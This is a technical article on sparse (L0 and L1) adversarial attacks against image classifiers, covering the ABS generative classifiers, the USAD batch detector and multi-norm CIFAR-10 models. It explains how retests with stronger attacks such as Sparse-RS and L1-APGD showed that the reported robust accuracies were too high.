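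Tramèr and colleagues doubted the claim before they ran any attack, because changing about 25 pixels can make people read a different digit. The figure comes from *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* by Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), who tried to change the digit itself rather than fool a particular network. For each test image, they slightly rotated, shifted, sheared or resized training images of other digits and found the one that differed from it in the fewest pixels. They grouped the differing pixels into clusters, tried every combination of clusters, and used a generative model to pick a result that looked like a real digit of the new class. Leaving out unnecessary clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average.

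Forty people then labeled 100 of these pictures mixed with ordinary digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of those who saw the picture agreed on the same new label. Successful changes took a median of 25 pixels and a mean of 25.9. The success rate is slightly uncertain. The text of the 2019 paper lists 48 changed labels, 34 unchanged and 18 without agreement, totaling 100, but its table gives a success rate of 55%. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, report 55 changed labels with the same 34 and 18, totaling 107.

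With either figure, people changed their answer on about half of the digits. If nearly all of those changes took 55 pixels or fewer, a classifier that agreed with people could not have robust accuracy much above 50% at that budget. People in Papernot and colleagues' study could still recognize most digits after JSMA, but JSMA picks pixels to confuse a network rather than a person.

A score of 77.7% is still possible in principle, because robust accuracy counts the original label as correct whatever the altered picture looks like. But a classifier could reach it only by ignoring strokes that people rely on. The Fourier defense appears to do this. On the digits that people had relabeled, it gave the new label only 38% of the time, compared with 80% for an undefended network in the 2020 paper and 54% for the baseline in the 2019 paper. With about 50 digits, the margin of error on the 38% is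 about 13 percentage points, so the gap to 54% is weak evidence and the gap to 80% is much stronger. The defense's correction step is also built to remove small groups of changed pixels, and an added stroke is such a group.

### USAD, a detector that judges whole batches

A defense can also leave the pictures alone and try to detect the attack. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, published such a detector in June 2026 and reported that it caught sparse attacks nearly every time. It gives one verdict for a whole batch of incoming images, usually 50:

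1. Run the batch and a reference set of clean images through the classifier and record the features in its second-to-last layer.
2. Compare how widely the features spread in the two sets.
3. Add slight random noise to each image 200 times and compare how the features vary in response.
4. Combine the two comparisons into one score, and raise an alarm if it is higher than about 95% of the scores from random reshuffles of the images between the two sets.

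The last step limits false alarms to about 5% of clean batches.

Zhou and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 against two attacks. Sparse-PGD, a white-box L0 attack, could change 10 to 100 pixels, and L1-APGD, a gradient attack for L1 budgets, ran at ε = 10, 20 and 30. The detector flagged every batch in nearly all of these settings and slightly fewer at ε = 10. These detection rates count batches rather than individual images, and every image in those batches was adversarial.

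An attacker can also mix adversarial images with clean ones. Zhou and colleagues tested this with an L∞ attack. With five adversarial images in a batch of 50, the detector raised an alarm 65% of the time. The rate fell to 15% with two adversarial images and 5% with one, which is no higher than for a clean batch. Larger batches help, but if the adversarial share is halved, equally reliable detection takes about four times as much data. Zhou and colleagues present USAD as a monitor that supplements detectors for single images.

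Zhou and colleagues also attacked the detector itself, but only under L∞ and L2. Their L∞ attack raised the classifier's loss while lowering the detection score. Detection fell from 100% to 81.8% in batches of 10 but stayed at 100% in batches of 30 or more. Their iterative L∞ attacks ran for only five steps. They also used a Carlini-Wagner attack under L2, which ran for 200 steps per image and included a term for evading the detector. USAD flagged only 44.8% of that attack's batches of 50.

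No L0 or L1 attack in the paper tried to evade the detector. The attacks targeted only the classifier, which leaves the same gap as in the original tests of the Fourier defense. The L1 result looks especially exposed because detection depended mostly on the feature-spread comparison. At ε = 10, that comparison alone flagged 97.7% of batches, while the noise comparison alone flagged only 23.1%. An L∞ attack aimed at feature spread cut that comparison's detection rate from 100% to 61.4% in batches of 50. An attacker could add the same detection term to the loss in L1-APGD or Sparse-PGD. Without such a test, the near-perfect figures apply only to attackers who ignore the detector and fill whole batches with adversarial images.

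## The ABS generative classifiers on MNIST

The Fourier defense cleaned up the picture and passed it to an ordinary network, which remained open to attack. Several defenses did the same with a learned model of images instead of the cosine transform. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) removed the separate classifier. Their method, analysis by synthesis (ABS), tries to reproduce the picture as each of the ten digits and returns the digit that fits best. They reported 78% robust accuracy at k = 12 for ABS and 82% for a variant called Binary ABS, compared with 19% for an ordinary network.

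### Classifying a digit by reproducing it

A variational autoencoder learns to reproduce images using two networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, z, and a decoder that turns z back into an image. Schott and colleagues trained ten autoencoders, one per digit, with eight numbers in z. The decoder for sevens can produce slanted or thick sevens, but it reproduces a three badly.

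To label a picture x, ABS gives each digit c the score

ℓ_c(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖²/(2σ²) − ‖z‖²/2 ] + constant.

Here G_c(z) is the image that digit c's decoder produces from z, ‖G_c(z) − x‖² is the sum of squared differences between that image and x, and σ sets how heavily those differences count. The second term penalizes unusual values of z. The score approximates the log-likelihood of x given digit c, so if all digits are equally common, the highest-scoring digit is the most probable one.

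Schott and colleagues used the encoders only in training, because an attacker could fool an encoder that guessed the best z in one step. To classify a picture, ABS instead tries 8,000 random values of z for each digit, picks the best and improves it with 50 gradient steps. Croce and colleagues, who later attacked the model, give a different count of 50 gradient steps repeated 1,000 times. On either count, a prediction takes far more computation than a single pass through an ordinary network.

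Binary ABS uses the same autoencoders but first rounds every pixel to black or white. It also multiplies each digit's score by a constant between 0.96 and 1.06. Both versions classify 99.0% of clean MNIST digits correctly. The approach did not carry over easily to colour photographs. A preliminary version for CIFAR-10 reached only 54% clean accuracy.

The score formula gives a reason to expect some L0 robustness. Suppose the true digit is a 1, the closest rival is a 7, and both reconstructions stay fixed. At one black pixel, the reconstruction of the 1 is 0.1 and the reconstruction of the 7 is 0.9. Turning the pixel white raises the squared error for the 1 from 0.01 to 0.81 and lowers the error for the 7 from 0.81 to 0.01, so the gap between them changes by 1.6. If both reconstructions were 0.1 there, both errors would rise by 0.8 and the gap would stay the same. An attacker therefore gains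 only from pixels where the two reconstructions differ. Changing one pixel can't move the gap by more than 2, even if ABS refits its reconstructions afterwards.

Schott and colleagues used similar reasoning to derive lower bounds for L2 and L∞ budgets. The mean L2 bound was 0.69 for ABS and 0.60 for Binary ABS, assuming that the search finds the best z. These bounds are too small to support the L0 claim, because turning one black pixel white is an L2 change of 1, so the only evidence for that claim came from attacks.

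### The Pointwise Attack and the first results

Schott and colleagues wrote that the structure of ABS prevents an attacker from computing gradients. For L2 and L∞, they estimated gradients numerically and also designed an adaptive attack, Latent Descent, which repeatedly moves the picture 1% of the way towards the best rival digit's reconstruction. Latent Descent can change nearly every pixel, so it is no use under a small L0 budget. There they relied on random noise and on a new black-box attack, the Pointwise Attack, which uses only the classifier's final label:

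1. Add salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, until the label is wrong.
2. Go through the changed pixels and restore each one to its original value if the label stays wrong without it.
3. Repeat step 2 until no single pixel can go back.

The attack was run ten times per image, and the smallest change was kept. The medians below are for the number of pixels that had to be changed to fool each classifier. The nearest-neighbour classifier returns the label of the most similar training image.

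| Classifier | Median, noise alone | Median, best attack | Robust accuracy at k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 44 | 9 | 19% |
| Network trained against L∞ attacks | 13.5 | 4 | 0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 161 | 10 | 34% |
| ABS | 182.5 | 22 | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 158.5 | 36 | 82% |

The network in the second row was the leading MNIST defense at the time, but it did worse against L0 attacks than an undefended network. The 2019 conference version of the paper has lower figures for the ABS models. Croce and colleagues quote robust errors from it of 31% for ABS and 23% for Binary ABS, which correspond to robust accuracies of 69% and 77%.

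The Pointwise Attack only removes pixels from its starting noise, so it can find only subsets of that noise, a limitation that matters more for a robust model. ABS typically fails only once about 182 of the 784 pixels are noisy. If those pixels are random, the probability that they include any particular set of 12 is about 1 in 50 million. Many sets of 12 might fool the model, but the attack can find only those contained in its ten noise patterns. It also gets no information from a near miss, because the label stays the same until the attack succeeds.

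### CornerSearch

The retest of ABS used two attacks that read the classifier's scores. The older one, CornerSearch, comes from Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*. It tests pixels one at a time and then combines the best ones:

1. Turn each pixel fully black and fully white in turn, and record the scores. This takes 1,568 queries on MNIST. In a colour image, each pixel has eight extreme colours, the corners of the colour cube, which give the attack its name.
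2. For each wrong class, rank these one-pixel changes by how far they raise that class's score relative to the true one. Make one more ranking for the best wrong class, whichever it is.
3. Draw k changes at random from the top N of a ranking, apply them all to the original picture and query the model. The change at rank i has probability (2N − 2i + 1)/N², so with N = 100 the first is 199 times as likely as the last.
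4. Make many draws from every ranking, starting with k = 2, and raise k until a picture fools the model or k reaches its limit.

Each draw starts from the original picture, so the search can't get stuck because of an early mistake. But the rankings rate each pixel separately, and pixels can have a different effect together. ABS refits its reconstructions after every change, so several new pixels that form part of a stroke may help the rival digit more than their separate effects suggest. If the reconstructions were fixed, the pixels' effects on the gap between two ABS digits would add up.

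### Sparse-RS

Sparse-RS searches one step at a time and can correct its earlier choices. It keeps track of a set M of k pixels and a corner colour for each of them. Croce and colleagues use as the loss the true class's score minus the best other score, which is negative once the model is fooled. The L0 version works as follows:

1. Choose k pixels at random, give each a random corner colour and compute the loss.
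2. Choose some pixels in M at random and restore their original values. Replace them with the same number of random pixels from outside M, each with a new random corner colour.
3. Query the model. Keep the new picture if its loss is lower, and otherwise go back to the previous one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss is negative or the queries run out.

The search changes at most k pixels and keeps every pixel value in the valid range, so the attack needs no projection and avoids the difficulties that gradient attacks have with the L0 constraint.

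The number of swapped pixels is α·k, rounded to a whole number of at least 1, and it shrinks over time, much as a gradient attack reduces its step size. With 10,000 queries, α starts at half of a chosen value α_init and falls in eight stages to one twentieth of it. The untargeted ImageNet attacks used an α_init of 0.3, so at k = 150 the attack swaps about 22 pixels at first and two at the end. With the same setting at k = 12, it would swap two pixels for the first 50 queries and one after that.

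With k = 150, Sparse-RS used random search to fool an ordinary ImageNet network on every image the network had labeled correctly, with a median of 25 queries. CornerSearch needs 401,408 queries per ImageNet image just to test single pixels. Sparse-RS later became the black-box member of the Sparse-AutoAttack ensemble.

### How many queries the search needs

Croce and colleagues analyzed a simplified case, a linear model with two classes and d binary features. Flipping feature i changes the loss by a fixed amount, so the best attack flips the k features for which this change is lowest. An attacker could measure all d changes separately, but that takes about d queries. Often any k good flips are enough, so they analyzed how long Sparse-RS, swapping one feature at a time, takes to find k flips that are all among the best m.

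Suppose i of the current k flips are already among the best m. A swap raises that number if it removes one of the k − i others, which has probability (k − i)/k, and adds one of the m − i good features still unused, which has probability (m − i)/(d − k). The search always accepts such a swap, because it lowers the loss. It never accepts one that reduces the number of good flips. The expected wait for the next good flip is therefore k(d − k)/((k − i)(m − i)) queries. Starting from no good flips and adding up the waits gives

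E[queries] = (d − k)k · Σ 1/((k − i)(m − i)) < (d − k)k(ln k + 2)/(m − k),

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k − 1.

An MNIST-sized problem with d = 784, k = 12 and m = 100 gives (d − k)k = 772 × 12 = 9,264 and ln 12 + 2 ≈ 4.485, so the bound is 9,264 × 4.485/88 ≈ 472 queries. The exact sum is 313 queries. The first good flip takes about 8 queries and the last about 104, because by then only one of the twelve features is still worth replacing.

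| Flips must be among the best | Expected queries | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 313 | 472 |
| 50 | 690 | 1,093 |
| 12 | 14,498 | none, since m = k |

Measuring every feature would take about 784 queries. Random search uses fewer only when the attacker can accept a fairly good set of features, and it would need many times more than 784 to find exactly the best twelve.

Binary ABS would fit this analysis if its reconstructions stayed fixed, because the gap between two digits' scores would then be linear in the black and white pixels. The real model refits its reconstructions, so the figure of 472 does not apply to it. The image version of Sparse-RS also picks colours at random, so on a black-and-white picture about half of the pixels it tries to change would keep their original value.

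### The retest

Croce and colleagues attacked both ABS models on 100 test images with k = 12. They allowed CornerSearch and Sparse-RS 50,000 queries each per image, which Sparse-RS split into five random restarts of 10,000. They did not rerun the Pointwise Attack, so its row gives the 2019 figures.

| Attack | Output used | ABS, robust error | Binary ABS, robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise Attack, 10 restarts | label | 31% | 23% |
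| CornerSearch | scores | 29% | 28% |
| Sparse-RS | scores | 55% | 51% |

Sparse-RS lowered the robust accuracy of ABS from 69% to 45% and that of Binary ABS from 77% to 49%. These results contradict the original medians of 22 and 36 pixels, because if 12 pixels can fool a model on more than half of the images, its median is at most 12.

Twelve pixels is also about half the median of 25 that Jacobsen and colleagues needed to make people read a different digit. Schott and colleagues hoped their models would fail mainly on images that people also find ambiguous. Their pictures of L2 attacks partly support this, but under L0 attacks both models appear to fail well before most people would.

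With 100 images, the sampling error on 55% or 51% is about ±10 percentage points. For Binary ABS, the true robust error could therefore be slightly below 50% and the median slightly above 12. The advantage over CornerSearch is more certain because both attacks ran on the same images. Even if no image had been broken by both, the gaps of 26 and 23 images would be significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test. The comparison with the Pointwise Attack is less certain because its figures may come from other images.

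The sample is probably small because querying the model takes so much computation. At the settings Schott and colleagues describe, one prediction compares the image with 80,000 random reconstructions and then takes 500 gradient steps. Attacking an image that withstands all 50,000 queries would take 25 million gradient steps.

### What the attacks have not settled

ABS still looks more robust than an ordinary network. It resisted Sparse-RS on 45% of images at k = 12, whereas Croce and Hein's PGD₀ attack reduced an ordinary MNIST network to 3.6% robust accuracy at k = 15. The small difference in budget is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but the attacks also differed. PGD₀ uses gradients, and neither Schott and colleagues nor Croce and colleagues ran a gradient attack on ABS under L0.

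Croce and Hein's results for three MNIST networks suggest how much this could matter. These are the robust accuracies at k = 15 on 500 images:

| Network | Pointwise Attack | CornerSearch | PGD₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.6% | 9.2% | 3.6% |
| Trained against L∞ attacks | 1.6% | 0.0% | 60.0% |
| Trained against L2 attacks | 73.0% | 55.4% | 34.0% |

PGD₀ was the strongest attack on two of the networks and by far the weakest on the third. Testers who left it out would have overestimated the L2-trained network's robust accuracy by at least 21 points, and testers who used only PGD₀ would have measured the L∞-trained network's at 60% instead of 0%. Sparse-RS is a stronger black-box attack than the two in the table, so adding a gradient attack to it might make less difference, but testers can't know this for ABS without trying one.

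Croce and colleagues thought calculating gradients through the whole search for z would take too much computation, but an attacker may not need to do it. At the best z, a tiny change in z has no first-order effect on the score, so the gradient of digit c's score with respect to the picture is (G_c(z) − x)/σ². ABS has already computed everything in this formula by the time it returns a label. The gradient is exact only if the search has found the best z, but Schott and colleagues say their search generally gets very close. Their Latent Descent attack already moves in this direction for the rival digit.

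An L0 attack could use the same information to find the pixels where the true digit's reconstruction and the rival's differ most, change twelve of them, let ABS refit, and repeat. Sparse-RS could also use that ranking to choose better swaps. Testers would not need to retrain the model, because Schott and colleagues released it for outside evaluation, and the *Model Zoo* tutorial for Foolbox, a library of attacks, explains how to download it.

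## Multi-norm CIFAR-10 models and the corrected L1 gradient attack

ABS did not extend to colour photographs, but adversarial training does. It usually trains a network on images attacked under one norm, most commonly L∞, and the network often remains vulnerable to attacks under other norms. Several groups therefore trained CIFAR-10 models against L∞, L2 and L1 attacks together. Three of these models had reported robust accuracies of 53% to 55% against L1 attacks at ε = 12. A corrected gradient attack later lowered these to between 46.5% and 51.9%, a much smaller drop than in the earlier cases.

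### Training against three norms

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proposed running one attack per norm on every training image. The network then trains either on all the attacked versions (the "avg" strategy) or only on the one with the highest loss ("max").

In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 model they call AVG with the avg strategy. They trained another with their own method, multi steepest descent (MSD), which runs one attack instead of three. At each iteration, MSD tries an L∞ step, an L2 step and an L1 step from the current image, projects each result onto the allowed set for that norm, and continues from the one with the highest loss.

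*Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2020) introduced MNG-AC, a method meant to reduce training time. It picks one of the three norms at random for each batch of training images. A small extra network adds noise to the images and learns which noise helps the classifier resist attacks. A penalty discourages the classifier from giving different predictions for the clean, attacked and noisy versions of an image. Training took 8.4 hours, compared with more than 16 for the paper's versions of avg, max and MSD.

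### The original tests

Maini and colleagues attacked the first 1,000 test images with three attacks and restarted each one ten times. One was a version of PGD for L1 budgets, with 100 iterations. The others were salt-and-pepper noise and the Pointwise Attack, which are L0 attacks, but their pictures also count under L1 if the total change is at most 12. These are the robust accuracies:

| Attack | AVG | MSD |
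|---|---|---|
| L1 PGD | 54.0% | 53.4% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 80.7% | 73.9% |
| Pointwise Attack | 77.0% | 69.7% |
| All three | 54.0% | 53.0% |

L1 PGD broke nearly all the images that were broken. The two black-box attacks broke only four more on MSD and none on AVG, so any weakness in L1 PGD would have directly affected the reported figures.

Madaan and colleagues report 65.4% robust accuracy for MNG-AC at ε = 2000/255 (about 7.84). The figure of 55.0% at ε = 12 comes from Croce and Hein, who list it as the reported value and say they confirmed the budget with Madaan and colleagues. The tests at 7.84 used four attacks. SLIDE, a gradient attack by Tramèr and Boneh, left 65.4%, and a PGD attack from the Foolbox library left 65.5%. Salt-and-pepper noise left 76.7%, and an optimization attack called EAD left 79.3%. The reported figure is the SLIDE result, so here too it depends on the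 strength of the L1 gradient attack.

### How SLIDE moves

Without the image box, the steepest L1 step changes a single value, so 100 iterations of plain L1 PGD can change at most 100 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values. Tramèr and Boneh found this too slow and designed SLIDE (sparse L1 descent) to change a fixed share of the values at once:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
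2. Select the values with the largest gradients. The usual share is 1%, or 31 values on CIFAR-10.
3. Move all of them by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the total change onto the L1 ball, the set of all changes that add up to at most ε, and then clip every value to the image box.

At ε = 12, Croce and Hein ran SLIDE with a total step of 3.06, so each of the 31 values moved by about 0.1 per iteration. The L1 PGD of Maini and colleagues similarly divides a total step of 1.0 among a random number of values, from 5 to 20, and leaves out values that would move beyond the box.

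### Why clipping after projection wastes budget

Projection onto the L1 ball shrinks every change by the same amount, λ, and sets any change smaller than λ to zero. The value of λ is set so that the sizes of the remaining changes add up to ε. But this calculation ignores the range of valid pixel values, so it counts changes toward ε that the clipping step then removes.

Suppose an image has two values, x = (0.9, 0.5), the budget is ε = 0.6, and a gradient step produces the point (1.9, 0.8).

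| | First value | Second value | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Proposed point | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| After projection onto the L1 ball (λ = 0.4) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| After clipping to the box | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Exact projection onto ball and box together | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The L1 projection allocates the entire budget of 0.6 to the first value and cancels the change to the second. Clipping then reduces the change to the first value to 0.1. The unused budget would have been enough for the proposed change to the second value.

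An exact projection finds the allowed picture nearest to the proposed point u. Let aᵢ = |uᵢ − xᵢ| be the proposed change to value i, and let rᵢ be the room that the box leaves in that direction, which is 1 − xᵢ for brightening and xᵢ for darkening. The task is to choose the changes wᵢ that minimize Σ(aᵢ − wᵢ)², with every wᵢ between 0 and rᵢ and a total of at most ε. A Lagrange multiplier λ for the budget gives wᵢ = aᵢ − λ wherever that lies between the two limits, so the solution is

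wᵢ = max(0, min(aᵢ − λ, rᵢ)), zᵢ = xᵢ + sign(uᵢ − xᵢ)·wᵢ,

where z is the projected picture. If the changes already fit the budget at λ = 0, then λ is 0. Otherwise λ is the number that makes them add up to exactly ε. In the example, λ = 0 gives changes of 0.1 and 0.3, which fit. If the budget were 0.3, λ would be 0.1 and the result would be (1.0, 0.7), which uses the full budget. Projecting and then clipping would still spend only 0.1.

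Projecting and then clipping uses the same formula with a λ that is often too large, because the L1 projection calculates λ without accounting for the limits on each value. The exact projection therefore keeps at least as much of the change to every value. It takes about as much computation, because the total change decreases piecewise linearly as λ grows, so an algorithm can find the right λ by sorting the points where the slope changes.

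Croce and Hein simulated attack steps on random images to measure how much of the L1 budget is lost to clipping. When a step changed fewer than 50 values, as SLIDE's do, the exact projection gave a point on the surface of the L1 ball, while projecting and then clipping gave a point far inside it. But SLIDE and the L1 PGD of Maini and colleagues improved only slightly when they used the exact projection, so the projection error accounts for only part of their weakness.

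Clipping only at the end, a more extreme version of the mistake, can ruin an attack. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) capped the change to each value in addition to the L1 budget. Projecting onto the capped set at every step gave success rates up to 88 percentage points higher than clipping a finished attack to the cap. A finished attack cannot use the budget that clipping frees, whereas SLIDE clips at every step and can make up some of the loss later. SLIDE's released code still uses its original projection.

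### The steepest step inside the box

Inside the box, the steepest step changes the values in order of gradient size, moving each to the edge of the box before changing the next. Let gᵢ be the gradient for value i and wᵢ the size of its change. If every change goes in the direction that raises the loss, the total predicted rise is Σ|gᵢ|wᵢ. Each unit of budget used on value i adds |gᵢ| to this sum until the value reaches the edge of the box, so moving budget from a value with a larger gradient to one with a smaller gradient can only reduce the sum.

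The step therefore changes as many values as it takes for their room to add up to ε. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average room is 0.5 and the step needs about 2ε values. The exact expectation follows from the fact that a step needs more than m values whenever the first m rooms add up to less than ε. With independent rooms U₁, U₂ and so on, the expected number of changed values is

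E[k] = Σ P(U₁ + … + U_m < ε),

where the sum runs from m = 0 to d − 1 and d is the number of values in the image. At ε = 12, this gives 24.67.

Real images can differ considerably from this average. If every value were either pure black or pure white, each would have room to move by either 1 or 0, and the step would change exactly 12 values. The best number of values to change depends on the image and the gradient, so no fixed share suits every image.

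### L1-APGD

Croce and Hein built a new attack, L1-APGD, around the exact projection and a step whose width adapts during the search. They did not use the steepest step itself, because changing only about 24 values at a time would make slow progress in 100 iterations. L1-APGD instead starts with wide steps and narrows them:

1. Set k, the number of values to move, to 20% of all values (614 on CIFAR-10), and set the total step size to ε.
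2. At each iteration, move the k values with the largest gradients by equal amounts, apply the exact projection, and remember the picture with the highest loss so far.
3. After every 4% of the iterations, count how many values the best picture changes and set k to two thirds of that number.
4. If k has fallen by more than 5% since the last check, reset the step size to ε and restart from the best picture. Otherwise, divide the step size by 1.5, but never let it fall below ε/10.

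While k is falling, the search is still finding sparser changes, so long steps are useful. When k stops falling, the search has probably settled on a region and needs finer steps. In Croce and Hein's tests, the number of values moved per step ended up near 2ε on average, although no rule in the attack requires this. The user sets only the number of iterations.

The full attack, L1-APGD, runs this procedure in three phases, with 30% of the iterations at a budget of 3ε, 30% at 2ε and the last 40% at ε. With ε = 12 and 100 iterations, it runs 30 iterations at 36, 30 at 24 and 40 at 12. Each later phase starts from the previous phase's result, projected onto the smaller set. The larger budgets help because the low-dimensional faces that probably hold the strongest adversarial examples are hard to reach from inside the allowed set, but they lie in the interior of a larger L1 ball, where the search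 can move around them freely. Images from the two larger budgets do not count as successes, because they lie outside the threat model.

L1 attacks can be strong without being very sparse. Using L1-APGD with a budget of 4, Shirian and colleagues fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on 96.0% of the images. When they capped each value's change at 16/255, which forces an attack to spread its full budget over at least 64 values, they still fooled it on 92.7%. The effect of such caps varied more among adversarially trained models.

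### The retest

Croce and Hein attacked AVG, MSD and MNG-AC on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 12. They compared L1-APGD with SLIDE and two minimum-norm attacks, EAD and B&B. EAD, the elastic-net attack, resembles Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack but also penalizes the sum of absolute changes. B&B, named after Brendel and Bethge, starts from an image the model already assigns to another class and follows the boundary between the classes towards the original image.

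SLIDE and B&B had ten restarts of 100 iterations each, and EAD had nine rounds of 1,000 iterations. L1-APGD had five runs of 100 iterations with the cross-entropy loss and five more with a targeted version of AutoAttack's scale-independent loss. The robust accuracies were:

| | AVG | MSD | MNG-AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 54.0% | 53.0% | 55.0% |
| SLIDE | 52.3% | 51.7% | 55.1% |
| EAD | 50.0% | 50.1% | 54.5% |
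| B&B | 49.0% | 47.7% | 51.9% |
| L1-APGD, both losses | 46.8% | 46.5% | 51.9% |

The full L1-AutoAttack ensemble, which adds two other attacks, gave the same three figures as L1-APGD. These were 7.2, 6.5 and 3.1 points below the claimed values, so the claims were too high, but most of the claimed robustness remained. AVG kept about 87% of its claimed robustness, whereas defensive distillation had lost nearly all of its claimed robustness under a repaired attack.

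The new figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, but they are probably close to the true values. Croce and Hein also combined SLIDE, EAD, B&B, the Pointwise Attack and another minimum-norm attack, ALMA, into an ensemble, which left robust accuracies of 47.3%, 46.8% and 51.8%, within half a point of L1-APGD on every model. B&B is an especially useful check because it approaches the decision boundary from the opposite side. They also found no sign of gradient masking, since the strongest black-box attack in the comparison left more than 62% robust accuracy on all three models.

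For MNG-AC, the fall of 3.1 points is no larger than the sampling margin for 1,000 images. But SLIDE left accuracy at 55.1% on the same images, so comparing it with L1-APGD does not depend on the original sample. L1-APGD broke 32 more images than SLIDE. That difference is significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test unless SLIDE broke more than 117 images that L1-APGD missed, which is unlikely because SLIDE broke only 269 in total.

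Madaan and colleagues published a robust accuracy of 65.4% at ε = 7.84, which also looks too high. L1-APGD reduced accuracy to 60.7% at ε = 8. Robust accuracy fell by about 2.2 points per unit of ε between budgets of 8 and 12, so the slightly larger budget explains less than half a point of the difference. However, the published figure is an average over three training runs, while Croce and Hein tested one model.

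Maini and colleagues' main claim for MSD was that 47.0% of images withstood every L∞, L2 and L1 attack they ran. L1-APGD alone leaves 46.5% correctly classified, so the combined figure can't be higher than that, apart from small differences between the test samples. It is probably lower, because L∞ attacks are likely to break some images that L1-APGD failed to break.

The retest also widened MNG-AC's lead over AVG from 1 point to about 5. A model that Croce and Hein trained against L1-APGD did even better under L1 attacks. Madaan and colleagues called that comparison unfair because MNG-AC has to resist attacks in three norms and gives up some L1 robustness to do so. Their objection to the ranking is reasonable, but it does not change MNG-AC's measured accuracy.

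### What lowered the figures

Several things differed between the old tests and the new one, and Croce and Hein's results make it possible to separate some of them. Each row below adds to or replaces part of the attack in the row above:

| Attack | AVG | MSD | MNG-AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIDE, one run | 53.8% | 53.2% | 56.1% |
| L1-APGD, cross-entropy, one run | 50.4% | 49.7% | 54.7% |
| L1-APGD, cross-entropy, five runs | 48.9% | 48.6% | 54.2% |
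| Five more runs with the targeted loss | 46.8% | 46.5% | 51.9% |

One run of SLIDE gives a result within 0.2 points of what Maini and colleagues measured with their own L1 PGD, so a change of model or test images cannot explain much of the later drop. On AVG and MSD, about half of the drop came from replacing SLIDE with L1-APGD, and the rest came from more runs and the targeted loss.

The choice of loss mattered most on MNG-AC. Replacing SLIDE with L1-APGD lowered its robust accuracy by only 1.4 points. Five runs with the targeted loss alone reduced robust accuracy to 52.0%, compared with 54.2% for five runs with cross-entropy. Correcting the projection and the steps but keeping cross-entropy would have missed most of the remaining overestimate.

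SLIDE's fixed share of values was also a problem. Croce and Hein ran it once with each of five shares:

| Share of values moved per step | AVG | MSD | MNG-AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (about 3 values) | 71.7% | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| 0.3% (9) | 64.4% | 58.5% | 58.2% |
| 1% (31), the default | 53.8% | 53.2% | 56.1% |
| 3% (92) | 51.8% | 51.7% | 57.0% |
| 10% (307) | 64.7% | 62.2% | 66.2% |
| L1-APGD, one run | 50.4% | 49.7% | 54.7% |

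SLIDE's default share worked well on MNG-AC, but 3% worked better on AVG and MSD. With the best share for each model, SLIDE would have come within 2 points of L1-APGD. A share of 0.1% would have been much worse than the default, overstating AVG's robust accuracy by at least 24.9 points.

L1-APGD avoids this tuning and takes almost no extra time. On one CIFAR-10 network, a single run on 1,000 images took 27 seconds, compared with 25 for SLIDE, 105 for EAD and 149 for B&B. On AVG, its advantage over SLIDE also grew with the budget. At ε = 16, one run left 38.9% robust accuracy and SLIDE left 45.9%, a gap about twice as large as at ε = 12.

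## Reported L1 accuracies of 81% and 60% retested with L1-AutoAttack

In Croce and Hein's retest, the three multi-norm models lost between 3 and 7 percentage points of accuracy, while two other CIFAR-10 models scored 66 and 52 points below their reported figures. The designers of those two models trained them against L∞ attacks and used L1 attacks only afterwards, to test whether the robustness carried over to a type of change absent from training.

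### Two claims about an unseen attack

Both models build on contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels. The network receives two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of an image and learns to give them similar representations, and to give different images dissimilar ones. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, added a third copy, which an L∞ attack alters until the network confuses it with another image. The network then learns to match this copy to its original. Xu and Yang (2020), in *Adversarial Momentum-Contrastive Pre-Training*, used a similar method but stored the representations of thousands of earlier images, so that the network learns to distinguish each new image from more of them. Both models were then adversarially trained with labels.

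| | Kim and colleagues | Xu and Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 91.34% | 83.20% |
| L1 attack | white-box PGD | PGD |
| L1 budget | ε = 12 | ε = 12 |
| Steps | 20, 40 or 100 | 50, with step size 1.2 |
| Reported L1 robust accuracy | 81.18% | 59.63% |

Both accuracies were reported at ε = 12, the same budget as the retest. Kim and colleagues list three step counts and don't say which one they used for the L1 figure, but the L∞ results in the same table match their 20-step runs. The L1 result mattered to their argument because they presented robustness to unseen attacks as a sign that their method was a more fundamental solution than ordinary adversarial training.

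The paper's own L2 results suggest that the L1 attack was weak. On the same network, an L2 attack with a budget of 0.25 left 70.75% robust accuracy, about 10 points less than the L1 attack left. Across 3,072 values, a change with an L2 norm of 0.25 has an L1 norm of at most 0.25·√3072 ≈ 13.9, reached only when every value changes by the same amount. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the L1 norm is about 0.8 times as large, or 11.1, which is within the L1 budget of ε = 12. Many of the images that fooled the network under the L2 attack were therefore probably valid L1 attacks that the L1 attack missed.

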